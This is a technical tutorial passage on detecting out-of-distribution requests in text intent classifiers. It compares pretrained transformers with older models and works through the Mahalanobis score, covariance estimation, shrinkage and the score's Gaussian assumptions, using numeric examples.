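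In one comparison, from *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2022), an ensemble of LSTMs trained from scratch outperformed BERT on CLINC150. The ensemble, which combines the predictions of several separately trained networks, had an AUROC of 92%, compared with 88% for the better of two BERT variants. But that BERT labelled only 79% of the supported requests correctly, whereas Larson and colleagues' BERT exceeded 96% on the same dataset, so it probably underrepresents what BERT can do. Even so, the ensemble's result shows that a model without a pretrained transformer can detect OOD requests fairly well on CLINC150. Ulmer and colleagues found the reverse on a Danish task, labelling names in news text, with tweets as the OOD data. Their BERT models all reached 86%, while the LSTMs were between 50% and 65%. That test had only 109 tweets, but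 a gap of more than 20 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Whether pretraining is the cause

"Without pretraining" is a loose description of most of the older models, because they use word2vec or GloVe vectors, which are trained on large text collections. *No Training Required* (2019) indicates how much such vectors contribute to classification. It compares sentence encoders whose own weights are random and untrained. Using pretrained word vectors instead of random ones improved the best results by 5.4 points on average across ten tasks, and by 9.3 points on SST-2.

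Replacing a GloVe ConvNet with BERT swaps one kind of pretraining for another. It also changes the architecture, the training text and the training objective, so several explanations are compatible with the results.

The transformers' higher classification accuracy probably does not fully explain why they are better detectors. In the sentiment table, they are the best at both, but within each group of models, the more accurate ones were not clearly better detectors. The LSTMs were about 2 points more accurate than the ConvNets but had AUROCs 12 to 20 points lower. RoBERTa was 3.7 points more accurate than BERT Base, with almost the same AUROC. Hendrycks and colleagues call the accuracy explanation flawed, and their results on background shift support them. The GloVe LSTM and BERT Base, both trained on IMDB, had nearly the same accuracy on IMDB (91.3% and 91.8%), but on SST-2 the LSTM fell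 to 79.9% and BERT only to 87.6%.

Image classifiers provide a cleaner test. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took networks pretrained on the same large image collection and fine-tuned them to recognise 100 kinds of object. A convolutional network reached 91.6% accuracy and a vision transformer 91.0%. With the Mahalanobis score, the convolutional network's AUROC on images of other kinds of object was 90.1% and the transformer's was 95.5%. Neither accuracy nor pretraining data can explain that gap. Self-attention, the mechanism that defines a transformer, isn't necessary for the higher AUROC, since a network built from simpler layers without it reached 95.3%.

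The amount of pretraining text alone is unlikely to explain why pretrained models detect out-of-distribution inputs better. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that GloVe was trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on only about 3 billion. The variety of the text is harder to rule out. Podolskiy and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa detects better than BERT because its pretraining data was larger and more diverse. With the Mahalanobis score on CLINC150, BERT Base had an FPR95 of 12.5%, against RoBERTa's 7.3%. In the sentiment experiments, however, RoBERTa's AUROC was practically the same as BERT Large's, and its false alarm rate was 12.5 points higher. RoBERTa's developers also changed the training procedure, so even a consistent advantage might not be due to the data alone.

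**Self-supervised training.** BERT's pretraining is self-supervised, meaning it needs no labels. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that this may help, because self-supervised training improved OOD detection in image models. But word2vec and GloVe don't need labels either, so if the objective matters, it is presumably because predicting a word from its whole context forces the network to represent much more than a fixed vector per word can. Fort and colleagues' image results give little support to the idea that self-supervision helps. They compared a vision transformer pretrained without labels to one pretrained with labels, and stopped the second early so that both had about 89% accuracy. The AUROCs were 88.8% without labels and 93.1% with them.

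Fort and colleagues also suggest that pretraining makes a classifier less likely to rely on shortcuts. A network trained from scratch can fit SST-2 by learning which words are positive or negative, without representing whether a text is about a film. A pretrained network already represents a text's subject in some form, and fine-tuning may preserve enough of this information for a detector to use. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments don't test it directly.

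### The controls that would separate the explanations

The most direct way to isolate the effect of pretraining is to compare a pretrained transformer with one that has the same architecture but starts from random weights and is trained only on the classifier's labelled data. Neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Podolskiy and colleagues included such a model. Ulmer and colleagues considered their datasets too small to train a transformer from scratch. The largest, CLINC150, had 15,000 training queries. A randomly initialised model would probably be less accurate than a pretrained one, so a fair comparison would need to stop fine-tuning the pretrained model early, when it reaches the same accuracy.

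Chen and colleagues did train randomly initialised versions of RoBERTa and T5, but to study calibration (how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy). Pretraining reduced the calibration error on SST-2 and on news topics, and made little difference on MNLI and Yahoo. It also consistently made the models more confident in their wrong predictions. Desai and Durrett (2020) had reported a more favourable result in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, with calibration errors on text from other domains up to 3.5 times lower than their baselines'. The two findings are compatible, because a more accurate model can have a lower overall calibration error while being more confident in its remaining mistakes.

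Pretraining can make a model more confident in its mistakes and still help MSP detect OOD requests. For example, if pretraining raises the top probability from 0.6 to 0.8 on OOD requests and from 0.7 to 0.99 on supported ones, the gap between them widens and detection becomes easier.

A second control would keep the architecture and objective fixed and change only the pretraining text, for example by replacing a broad collection with the classifier's own unlabelled messages. Fort and colleagues ran a similar experiment on bacterial DNA. They pretrained a BERT-style model on the task's own unlabelled sequences, then fine-tuned it to recognise ten classes of bacteria. Its AUROC on unknown classes was 77.5% with the Mahalanobis score, against 64.8% for a ConvNet without pretraining. The architecture changed too, and the pretraining data included the unlabelled validation set, which probably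 contained other unknown bacteria. Still, the result suggests that a broad outside corpus may not be essential. That would matter to a bank whose customers write in a language without a good pretrained model, since the bank may have millions of unlabelled messages.

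## Computing the Mahalanobis score step by step

Many of the best results quoted so far came from the Mahalanobis score. The score is the squared distance from a text's embedding to the nearest class mean, measured in units of the classes' shared covariance. It needs no OOD examples or further training, so a bank can add it to a finished classifier. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the score for image classifiers, and Podolskiy and colleagues applied the same formulas to intent classification.

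An ordinary distance weights every direction in the embedding space equally. But ID embeddings usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so a step of two units is more unusual in a direction where they hardly vary. The Mahalanobis score accounts for this by dividing by the variance.

### The procedure

The developer starts with $N$ labelled ID texts in $K$ classes. Text $i$ has the label $y_i$, and class $c$ has $N_c$ texts.

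1. Run the encoder on every text and keep one embedding $h_i$, a vector of $D$ numbers.
2. Average the embeddings in each class to get the class means: $\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} h_i$.
3. Subtract from each embedding the mean of its own class, and pool the results from all classes into one covariance matrix: $\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} (h_i - \mu_c)(h_i - \mu_c)^\top$.
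4. Invert $\Sigma$, or compute its pseudo-inverse if it has no inverse.
5. For a new text with embedding $h$, compute the squared distance to every class mean and keep the smallest: $d(h) = \min_c\, (h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$.

These are Lee and colleagues' formulas, with the sign of their score reversed. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each coordinate around the class means, and the other entries are the covariances between pairs of coordinates. If the covariances are all zero, the squared distance is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by the variance of its coordinate.

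### An example in two dimensions

This example uses a classifier with two classes, transferring money and paying a bill, and two-dimensional embeddings. The class means are (0, 0) and (6, 0), and the shared covariance is diag(4, 0.25). The embeddings of ID texts therefore typically differ from their class mean by about 2 units along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. Two new texts have the embeddings $x = (3, 0)$ and $y = (0, 2)$.

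The point $x$ is 3 units from both means along the first axis, so both squared distances are 3²/4 = 2.25. For $y$, the squared distance to the transfer mean is 2²/0.25 = 16, and the squared distance to the bill mean is 6²/4 + 16 = 25.

| Text | Ordinary distance to nearest mean | Mahalanobis score | Probability of the top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = (3, 0)$ | 3 | 2.25 | 50% |
| $y = (0, 2)$ | 2 | 16 | 98.9% |

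Although $y$ is nearer to a class mean in ordinary distance, its score is about seven times as high, because it lies four standard deviations out along an axis where ID texts hardly vary.

The last column comes from treating each class as a Gaussian with the shared covariance. The density of class $c$ at $h$ is proportional to $e^{-\frac{1}{2}(\text{squared distance})}$. If both classes are equally common, the odds that $y$ is a transfer request are $e^{(25 - 16)/2} = e^{4.5}$, or about 90 to 1, which is a probability of 98.9%. MSP would therefore rate $x$ as far more out-of-distribution than $y$, the reverse of the Mahalanobis ranking.

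The reason becomes clear when the squared distance is multiplied out. The term $h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h$ is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized. With class shares $\pi_c$, what remains is

$$p(c \mid h) \propto \exp\left(\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} h - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c + \log \pi_c\right)$$

This has the same form as a classification layer followed by softmax. Lee and colleagues therefore tried fitting Gaussians to a softmax classifier's embeddings, although the match doesn't prove that the embeddings are Gaussian. In the example, the difference between the two logits is $1.5h_1 - 4.5$, which doesn't depend on the second coordinate. If $y$ moved to (0, 200), the classifier would still assign a 98.9% probability to a transfer, but the Mahalanobis score would rise to 160,000.

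In general, the differences between $K$ logits depend on at most $K - 1$ directions in the embedding space, those that separate the classes. With the bank's three actions and 768-dimensional embeddings, a text's embedding can be arbitrarily far from typical values along at least 766 directions without changing the softmax output.

*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) tested how much those other directions matter in an image classifier with ten classes. Kamoi and Kobayashi sorted the 512 directions of its embedding space by variance, from highest to lowest. Classification accuracy was 94.1% with only the first nine directions, as good as with all 512, but 20.5% with only the remaining 503. For detecting photographs of house numbers as OOD, the first nine had an AUROC of 88.1% and the remaining 503 had 94.1%. Podolskiy and colleagues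 saw a similar pattern in RoBERTa after fine-tuning it on CLINC150's 150 intents. OOD queries differed from ID queries mainly in the directions after the 150th, where ID queries hardly varied. The pattern did not appear in RoBERTa before fine-tuning.

The example $x$ also illustrates a weakness of the Mahalanobis score. ID texts in two dimensions score about 2 on average, so a balance question halfway between the two classes would get an ordinary score of 2.25, even though the classifier could not choose between them.

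### Layer and token

The embedding can come from any layer, and papers use different ones. Zhou and colleagues use the vector for the start-of-text token as it enters the softmax layer, while Uppaal and colleagues take that token's vector from the penultimate layer. Uppaal and colleagues could use the score without fine-tuning RoBERTa because the score needs labels only for the class means. "Penultimate layer" is ambiguous because RoBERTa's usual classification head has another layer between the encoder and the softmax. The developer must use the same layer and token for fitting and scoring, with dropout (the random zeroing of values during training) switched off both times.

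Lee and colleagues also combined scores from several layers. With house numbers as OOD data, this raised the AUROC of their ten-class image classifier from 93.9% to 98.4%. However, they weighted the layers using a small model trained on validation data that included OOD images. Another refinement slightly changed each input's pixels before scoring, which has no direct equivalent for text because tokens are discrete. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports that researchers have since moved to using only the features that enter the classification layer.

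### Which texts to fit on

Lee et al. and Podolskiy et al. compute the class means and covariance from the classifier's training data, while Zhou et al. use held-out ID validation data. The choice matters because new ID texts tend to lie farther from the class means than the texts used to compute them.

Fine-tuning can pull the embeddings of the training texts together. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained image classifiers well past zero training error. In most of their experiments, the embeddings of the training images shrank almost to a single point per class, but those of the test images did not. If the same happens to a text encoder, a covariance matrix fitted on the training texts will underestimate how much the embeddings of new texts vary.

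If the covariance were too small by the same factor in every direction, every score would rise by that factor, and the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same. Uneven shrinkage can change both. Suppose overfitting cuts the training variance along the second axis of the example from 0.25 to 0.01. A new ID text at (0, 0.5), one standard deviation out under the original covariance, then scores 25 instead of 1. A text at (12, 0), three standard deviations beyond the bill mean, still scores 9, so it ranks as more familiar than the ID text.

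The other reason is sampling error, which occurs even if the encoder has never seen the texts. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, the average squared distance of the fitting texts to their own class means is exactly $D$, whatever the embeddings look like. The average for new texts is higher. *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc, 2022) demonstrates this with simulated Gaussian points in 2,000 dimensions. When the model was fitted to 5,000 points, those points had an average unsquared distance of about 45, but an outlier's distance had to exceed 62 to stand out from new ordinary points. With 20,000 points, the limit fell to 50.

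For Gaussian embeddings and equally large classes, standard theory gives the expected squared distance of a new ID text to its own class mean:

$$D \left(1 + \frac{1}{N_c}\right) \frac{N}{N - K - D - 1}$$

For CLINC150 and a 768-dimensional encoder, this is about 826 when the fit uses the 15,000 training queries, or 8% above 768. When the fit uses the 3,000 validation queries, it is about 1,163, or 51% above. Fitting on held-out data therefore removes the effect of overfitting but can add substantial sampling error.

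Fitting on training data and fitting on validation data have both worked. Podolskiy and colleagues fit on training data and got strong results on CLINC150. Zhou and colleagues fit on only 872 validation snippets, with SST-2 as ID data, and averaged an AUROC of 96.9%, though against far-OOD text. A developer can try both and compare them on ID and OOD texts that neither fit has used. The threshold should also be set on ID texts outside the fit, because a threshold set on the fitting texts would reject too many legitimate requests.

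### Too few texts and the pseudo-inverse

Once the class means are subtracted, $N$ texts can vary in at most $N - K$ directions. With 768 dimensions and 150 classes, $\Sigma$ therefore has no inverse unless there are at least 918 texts. The usual remedy is a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the variance in the directions that have any and gives the other directions a weight of zero.

A weight of zero makes the detector ignore deviations in directions where the fitting texts did not vary. If all the fitting texts in the example had a second coordinate of 0, $\Sigma$ would be diag(4, 0) and its pseudo-inverse diag(0.25, 0). The point $y$ would then score 0, as if it were a perfectly typical transfer request.

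In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) measured how much estimating the covariance from too few texts hurts detection on ROSTD. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on five examples for each of 12 intents and computed the covariance from the same 60 texts. The AUROC was 85.0% and the FPR95 was 75.4%. When they kept the same encoder but computed the covariance from about 30,000 texts, the AUROC rose to 98.9% and the FPR95 fell to 4.9%. Most of the gain came from the first 400 texts. The encoder had evidently learned good embeddings from 60 examples, and the weak initial results were due to the poor covariance estimate.

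A pseudo-inverse is not always this harmful. Zhou and colleagues used one with a 1,024-dimensional RoBERTa and 545 validation questions from TREC-10, so their matrix covered little more than half the directions. Their AUROC against other datasets still averaged 99.0%.

### Shared, per-class or diagonal covariance

The shared matrix is an average of the classes' covariance matrices, weighted by class size. If 90% of the bank's training messages are transfer requests, it mostly describes how transfer requests vary. Using a separate matrix $\Sigma_c$ for each class would avoid this but needs far more data. CLINC150, for example, has 100 training queries per intent, which can show variation in at most 99 of the 768 directions.

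Per-class covariance matrices also require a different score. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) explains that the distance alone then no longer ranks texts by density, so the full log-likelihood is needed. In practice, this means adding $\log \det \Sigma_c$ to the squared distance. Suppose that transfer requests have a variance of 0.01 along each of two axes, fraud reports have a variance of 100, and the means are 10 units apart. A message 0.3 units from the transfer mean has a squared distance of 9 to transfers and only about 1 to fraud, so the distance alone favours fraud. The log-determinants are −9.2 for transfers and 9.2 for fraud. Adding them gives about −0.2 for transfers and 10.2 for fraud, and the lower score correctly matches the message to transfers.

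A diagonal matrix keeps the variance of each coordinate and ignores correlations. It is invertible even with few texts, as long as every coordinate varies. In Talur and colleagues' experiments with five examples per intent, switching to a diagonal matrix raised the AUROC from 85.1% to 93.9% on ROSTD and from 76.6% to 90.5% on SNIPS. With ten examples for each of CLINC150's 150 intents, or 1,500 texts, the full matrix was slightly better (96.1% against 95.7%). Shrinkage is a compromise that blends the full matrix with a simpler one.

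Maciejewski and colleagues compared the options on image classifiers and found that none was consistently best. With house numbers as OOD data, the shared matrix scored 91.1% on one network, against 86.6% for per-class diagonal matrices, but 81.8% against 85.9% on another. The test somewhat disadvantaged per-class matrices because it compared distances without the log-determinants. For a text classifier with thousands of examples spread over many classes, the shared matrix is a sensible default.

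### One mean and no labels

Kamoi and Kobayashi proposed a simpler version, the marginal Mahalanobis distance, which ignores the classes. It uses the mean $\mu$ of all ID embeddings and the covariance around that mean:

$$d(h) = (h - \mu)^\top \Sigma_{\text{all}}^{-1} (h - \mu), \qquad \Sigma_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (h_i - \mu)(h_i - \mu)^\top$$

If the two classes in the example are equally common, the overall mean is (3, 0). The variance along the first axis now includes the gap between the classes, so it grows from 4 to 4 + 3² = 13. The point $y$ scores 3²/13 + 16 = 16.7, almost the same as before. The point $x$ scores 0, the lowest possible score, so it is treated as maximally familiar even though few training texts may lie near it.

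Despite this, Kamoi and Kobayashi's one-mean version matched the original at 93.9% AUROC on house numbers. Podolskiy and colleagues also found little difference on intents, and the one-mean version's performance fell less when they reduced the training data. It also suits tasks without classes. For models that generate text, *AP-OOD* (2026) describes a version that averages each input's token embeddings and fits one Gaussian to the averages. A bank could fit the one-mean version to unlabelled customer messages if it first removed the unsupported requests.

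### Memory and time

With 768 dimensions and 150 classes, the inverse covariance matrix has 589,824 entries and the class means have 115,200. At four bytes per entry, they take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Storing a separate matrix for each class would take about 354 megabytes, not much less than a base-size RoBERTa.

The developer inverts the matrix only once per model, which takes well under a second on an ordinary computer. Scoring a text directly from the formula takes about 88 million multiplications, because the software multiplies by a 768 × 768 matrix separately for each class. It is faster to factor the inverse as $\Sigma^{-1} = A^\top A$ and store $A\mu_c$ for each class. For each new text, the software then computes $Ah$ once and takes its squared Euclidean distance to each stored vector. This takes about 0.7 million multiplications, less than a thousandth of what the encoder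 uses for a ten-token request.

Fitting can also use a sample of the training data. In *TrustMix* (2026), 1% was enough for a large image collection and a set of Amazon texts. But the number of texts matters more than the percentage. One percent of CLINC150's training set could be a single query per intent, in which case each query would equal its class mean and the covariance would be zero.

If the bank later adds a balance lookup, it can extend the detector without retraining the encoder. Lee and colleagues compute the new class's mean and covariance $\Sigma_{K+1}$ and replace the shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$ with $\frac{K}{K+1}\Sigma + \frac{1}{K+1}\Sigma_{K+1}$. The update gives every class equal weight, so it suits classes of similar size.

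### Symptoms of a faulty fit

All but the last of these symptoms show up on ID texts alone.

- The fitting texts' average squared distance to their own class means differs from $D$ (or from the rank of $\Sigma$, with a pseudo-inverse). This points to a coding error, such as centring on the overall mean or leaving dropout on.
- Some squared distances are negative, or scores change noticeably at higher numerical precision. The matrix is then too close to having no inverse.
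- Assigning each held-out text to the class with the nearest mean gives much lower accuracy than the softmax. Lee and colleagues found the two about equally accurate on three image datasets.
- Held-out ID texts score much higher than the fitting texts, by more than sampling error would explain. The encoder has probably overfitted.
- One class has much higher held-out scores than the others. It may have too few examples, or vary more widely than the shared covariance allows.
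- Scores rise and fall with the length of the embedding vector. Müller and Hein saw this in an image model that accepted 58.2% of OOD images at a threshold accepting 95% of ID images. A slightly less accurate model without the problem accepted 31.3%.
- The AUROC on obviously foreign text is far below 50%. The likeliest cause is a reversed sign, which is easy to copy from the literature. Zhou and colleagues define a high score as foreign but print the formula with a minus sign, while Uppaal and colleagues define a high score as familiar and print it without one.

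## The Gaussian assumptions behind the Mahalanobis score

The Mahalanobis score comes from a probability model in which every class of embeddings is a Gaussian cloud. The formula still produces a number when that model is wrong, and it often produces a useful one, but some violations do real damage. The model assumes four things:

1. The embeddings in each class follow a Gaussian distribution.
2. All classes have the same covariance matrix.
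3. The fitting texts are numerous enough to estimate that matrix.
4. Foreign texts have embeddings where the density of every class is low.

Write $d_c(h)$ for the squared Mahalanobis distance from an embedding $h$ to the mean of class $c$. The class's Gaussian density $p_c$ then satisfies

$$-2 \log p_c(h) = d_c(h) + \log\det\Sigma + D\log 2\pi$$

The last two terms are the same for every text and class, so ranking texts by distance to the nearest class mean is the same as ranking them by density under the best-fitting class. This equivalence depends on the classes being Gaussian with a shared covariance, and on a good estimate of that covariance. Even if these conditions hold, no amount of ID data can show whether low density is related to being out-of-distribution.

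### What a softmax layer implies about the embeddings

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by noting that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance give class probabilities of the softmax form, as derived earlier. They conclude that the embeddings of a trained softmax classifier "might also follow" such a distribution.

The implication holds in only one direction, because a perfect softmax classifier is compatible with any overall distribution of embeddings. Multiplying any distribution $p(h)$ of embeddings by any softmax classifier $p(c \mid h)$ gives a valid joint distribution of embeddings and labels, for which the classifier's probabilities are exactly right.

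The two-class example with means (0, 0) and (6, 0) and covariance diag(4, 0.25) shows how the score can fail when the embeddings aren't Gaussian. Suppose the second coordinate is always either 0.5 or −0.5, with equal probability in both classes, instead of being Gaussian. Its mean and variance are still 0 and 0.25, so the fitted means and covariance don't change. The class probabilities don't change either, because the second coordinate carries no information about the class. The embedding (0, 0) therefore still gets a score of 0, the most familiar score possible, even though no ID text has that embedding.

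In Lee and colleagues' image experiments, nearest-mean classification matched the softmax's accuracy. This is weak support for the Gaussian model, because the distribution could have any shape in the directions that don't affect classification.

Kamoi and Kobayashi call the shared covariance implausible. A softmax layer compares embeddings with class weights through inner products, so each class tends to spread along its own ray from the origin. Suppose transfer requests have mean (10, 0) and covariance diag(4, 0.25), while bill payments have mean (0, 10) and covariance diag(0.25, 4). If the classes are equally common, the shared matrix is diag(2.125, 2.125), which describes neither class. An ordinary transfer request at (14, 0), two standard deviations from the transfer mean, scores 7.5, while a text at (10, 2.5), five standard deviations from that mean, scores only 2.9.

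### Tests of normality

The most direct tests are on image models. Müller and Hein subtracted the class means from the embeddings of more than a million training images and compared the results with a Gaussian along several directions. For two vision transformers, SwinV2 and DeiT3, extreme values were much more common than in a Gaussian. For a third, ViT-augreg, the fit was close, and the Mahalanobis score worked much better than on the other two.

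They also checked the lengths of the embedding vectors. In high dimensions, Gaussian vectors all have nearly the same length. With 1,024 independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1, for example, the length is about 32 with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The lengths of SwinV2's embeddings varied far more than its fitted Gaussians predicted, both within classes and between them.

To test the assumption that all classes share one covariance, Müller and Hein measured how far each class's variance departs from the shared variance, averaging the squared relative difference over all directions. The result was 0.26 for SwinV2, 0.24 for DeiT3 and 0.05 for ViT-augreg. The square roots of these values give a typical difference of about 50% for the first two models and 22% for the third.

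There is less evidence for text. In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) fitted one Gaussian to the token vectors at each layer of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They acknowledge that Hennigen and colleagues had found embeddings that were not Gaussian, but they use a Gaussian because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, and so adds the fewest further assumptions. This makes it a sensible default, but doesn't show whether the embeddings are Gaussian.

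Their results are a better defence of the Gaussian assumption. With RoBERTa, the Gaussian gave the unacceptable sentence of a pair the lower density 83% of the time. The best model in the paper that introduced the benchmark reached 80.1%, although Salazar and colleagues had since reached 86.5% with a larger RoBERTa. Mixtures of several Gaussians and a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the data, did not do significantly better. So a failed normality test doesn't imply that a more flexible model would detect out-of-distribution text better.

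*Rainproof* (2022) describes a clearer failure in text generation, where encoder embeddings from translation models formed several separate clusters that a single Gaussian fits badly. Fitting one mean per class reduces this problem in classification but may not remove it. In a banking classifier, for example, the transfer intent could contain one cluster of payments to friends and another of transfers between a customer's own accounts. The class mean would then lie in the gap between the two clusters.

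None of these tests used whole-text embeddings from a fine-tuned text classifier, but a developer can easily run one that does. If the embeddings are Gaussian and the covariance estimate is accurate, the squared distances of new ID texts to their own class means follow a chi-squared distribution with $D$ degrees of freedom. For 768 dimensions, this distribution has a mean of 768 and a standard deviation of 39, so 95% of the distances should lie between about 693 and 847. A much wider spread points to heavy tails, unequal covariances or both.

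### Why the score can work anyway

A detector only needs a score that tends to be higher for out-of-distribution (OOD) texts, and the Mahalanobis distance can provide one even if the Gaussian model is wrong. We also don't need the Gaussian assumption to show that in-distribution (ID) texts rarely get very high scores. Under any distribution with the fitted means and covariance, the average squared distance of an ID text to its own class mean is $D$, the feature dimension, so by Markov's inequality at most 5% of ID texts can have a squared distance above $20D$. This bound is far too loose for setting a threshold.

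The more informative explanation comes from rewriting the score as a sum over principal components, as Kamoi and Kobayashi do. Let $v_1, \dots, v_D$ be the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, which are perpendicular directions, and let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ be the variances of ID embeddings along them, from largest to smallest. Then

$$d_c(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{\left(v_i^\top (h - \mu_c)\right)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

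Each term in the squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared number of standard deviations between the text and the class mean in one direction. Over the texts used for fitting, each term averages 1, whether the variance in that direction is large or tiny. A small departure in a direction where in-distribution texts hardly vary can therefore add more to the distance than a large departure in a direction where they vary widely.

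Low-variance directions often reflect correlations between coordinates. Suppose two coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Their principal components are the sum direction, with variance 1.9, and the difference direction, with variance 0.1. A departure of (1, 1) scores 1.05, while a departure of (1, −1) scores 20, even though each coordinate is one standard deviation from its mean in both cases. Maciejewski and colleagues saw the same effect in simulations with 2,000 dimensions, where outliers became much easier to separate when half the ID coordinates were correlated and the outliers' coordinates weren't.

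In Kamoi and Kobayashi's image classifier, the first nine of 512 directions held about 70% of the variance and were enough for classification, but the low-variance directions contributed most to detection. Kamoi and Kobayashi therefore reasoned that the distance and softmax confidence use different information and should work well together. They combined the one-mean version of the distance with ODIN, a refined softmax score, and tested the combination on a kind of OOD image not used for tuning. With 100 image classes as ID data, the combination's AUROC was 86.3%, compared with 74.1% for the distance alone and 68.2% for ODIN alone.

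Podolskiy and colleagues examined the geometry of text embeddings after fine-tuning on CLINC150. RoBERTa's 150 class means were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08. They were also almost equal in length, with an average of 19.75 and a standard deviation of 0.23. The class means of a convolutional network were less well separated, with an average cosine of 0.35, and their lengths varied more, with an average of 23.07 and a standard deviation of 1.38.

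The class means were nearly perpendicular, as one would expect from a classifier that pushes its classes as far apart as possible. When $K$ vectors of equal length are spread as far apart as possible, the cosine between every pair is $-1/(K-1)$, or −0.007 for 150 classes. ID queries also pointed in nearly the same direction as their class means, with an average cosine of 0.96, so about 8% of a typical query's squared length lies outside the direction of its own mean.

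Since 150 means span at most 150 directions, nearly all the ID variation lies in a small part of the embedding space. Training does not force foreign queries to stay within that part. This would explain why foreign queries stood out in the components after the 150th, and why that pattern was absent before fine-tuning and in the convolutional network. It would also explain why ordinary distance, which gives those low-variance components no extra weight, did far worse than every version of the Mahalanobis score. The explanation does not require the classes to be Gaussian, but it depends on this geometry, which Podolskiy and colleagues warn an overfitted encoder could spoil.

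### Too few texts and shrinkage

Having too little training data harms the Mahalanobis score more obviously than having features that aren't Gaussian. With five examples for each of CLINC150's 150 intents, the 750 texts can vary around their class means in at most 600 of RoBERTa's 768 dimensions, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. The pseudo-inverse ignores the directions in which the training texts don't vary, which may be the ones that distinguish out-of-distribution texts.

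Shrinkage fills them in. Talur and colleagues replace the matrix with

$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\bar\lambda I$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is the average of the variances $\lambda_i$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. The directions stay the same, but each variance $\lambda_i$ becomes $(1-\alpha)\lambda_i + \alpha\bar\lambda$. A variance of zero turns into a small positive number, and the largest variances fall slightly.

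In the earlier example with an estimated covariance of diag(4, 0), the pseudo-inverse gave the point $y = (0, 2)$ a score of 0. The average of the two estimated variances is 2, so shrinkage with $\alpha = 0.1$ gives diag(3.8, 0.2). The score of $y$ is then 4/0.2 = 20, which is close to its score of 16 under the true covariance.

Talur and colleagues fixed $\alpha$ at 0.1 in all their experiments. They also tried the Ledoit-Wolf estimator, which computes $\alpha$ from the data to minimise the expected squared error of the matrix. The table gives AUROCs with five examples per intent, averaged over 20 random training sets. ROSTD-coarse is ROSTD with its 12 intents merged into three.

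| Dataset | Fitting texts | Pseudo-inverse | Shrinkage | Ledoit-Wolf | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD-coarse | 15 | 71.4% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 93.0% |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.6% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 89.3% |
| ROSTD | 60 | 85.1% | 94.4% | 94.3% | 92.1% |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 94.1% |

Without shrinkage, the Mahalanobis score did much worse than MSP on the three smallest fits. With shrinkage, it beat MSP on all four datasets, by at most about 2 points. On ROSTD, shrinkage cut the false alarm rate at 95% detection from 36.2% to 19.3%, so a bank with similar results would turn away about half as many legitimate requests.

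Shrinkage helps more when the covariance estimate is poor. On CLINC150, where the fit already covered most directions, it raised the AUROC by only half a point. With ten examples per intent, or 1,500 texts, the AUROC was 96.1% with or without shrinkage. On SNIPS, which had only 50 texts at that setting, shrinkage still raised the AUROC from 85.3% to 90.7%.

A large $\alpha$ reduces the extra weight that the score gives to low-variance directions. At $\alpha = 1$, every direction has the same variance and the score is just a rescaled Euclidean distance. A value around 0.1, or the Ledoit-Wolf value, is a reasonable start for a new assistant with a handful of examples per intent.

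### Near-OOD text and the relative Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis score can fail on near-OOD text even when the covariance is estimated perfectly. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, attribute this to directions that hold no useful information. Suppose an OOD text lies eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean in one direction and is ordinary in the other 1,023. The departure adds 64 to its squared distance, but the sum over 1,024 ordinary directions varies from text to text with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 1024} \approx 45$. A departure that is obvious in its own direction is therefore only moderate in the total score. A normal approximation gives an AUROC of about 83% for separating such texts from in-distribution ones.

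Ren and colleagues simulated this situation with two classes and measured 83.1%. They saw something similar in an image classifier with 100 classes, where OOD images of other objects differed from ID images in the 120 directions with the highest variance and hardly at all in the rest. Kamoi and Kobayashi found the reverse for images of house numbers, which are far-OOD. The directions that matter therefore depend on the OOD inputs, so a developer can't safely discard either the high-variance or the low-variance directions in advance.

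Their repair is the relative Mahalanobis distance. It subtracts the one-mean distance $d_0(h)$, which comes from a background Gaussian fitted to all the ID embeddings without regard to class, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$:

$$d_{\text{rel}}(h) = \min_c d_c(h) - d_0(h)$$

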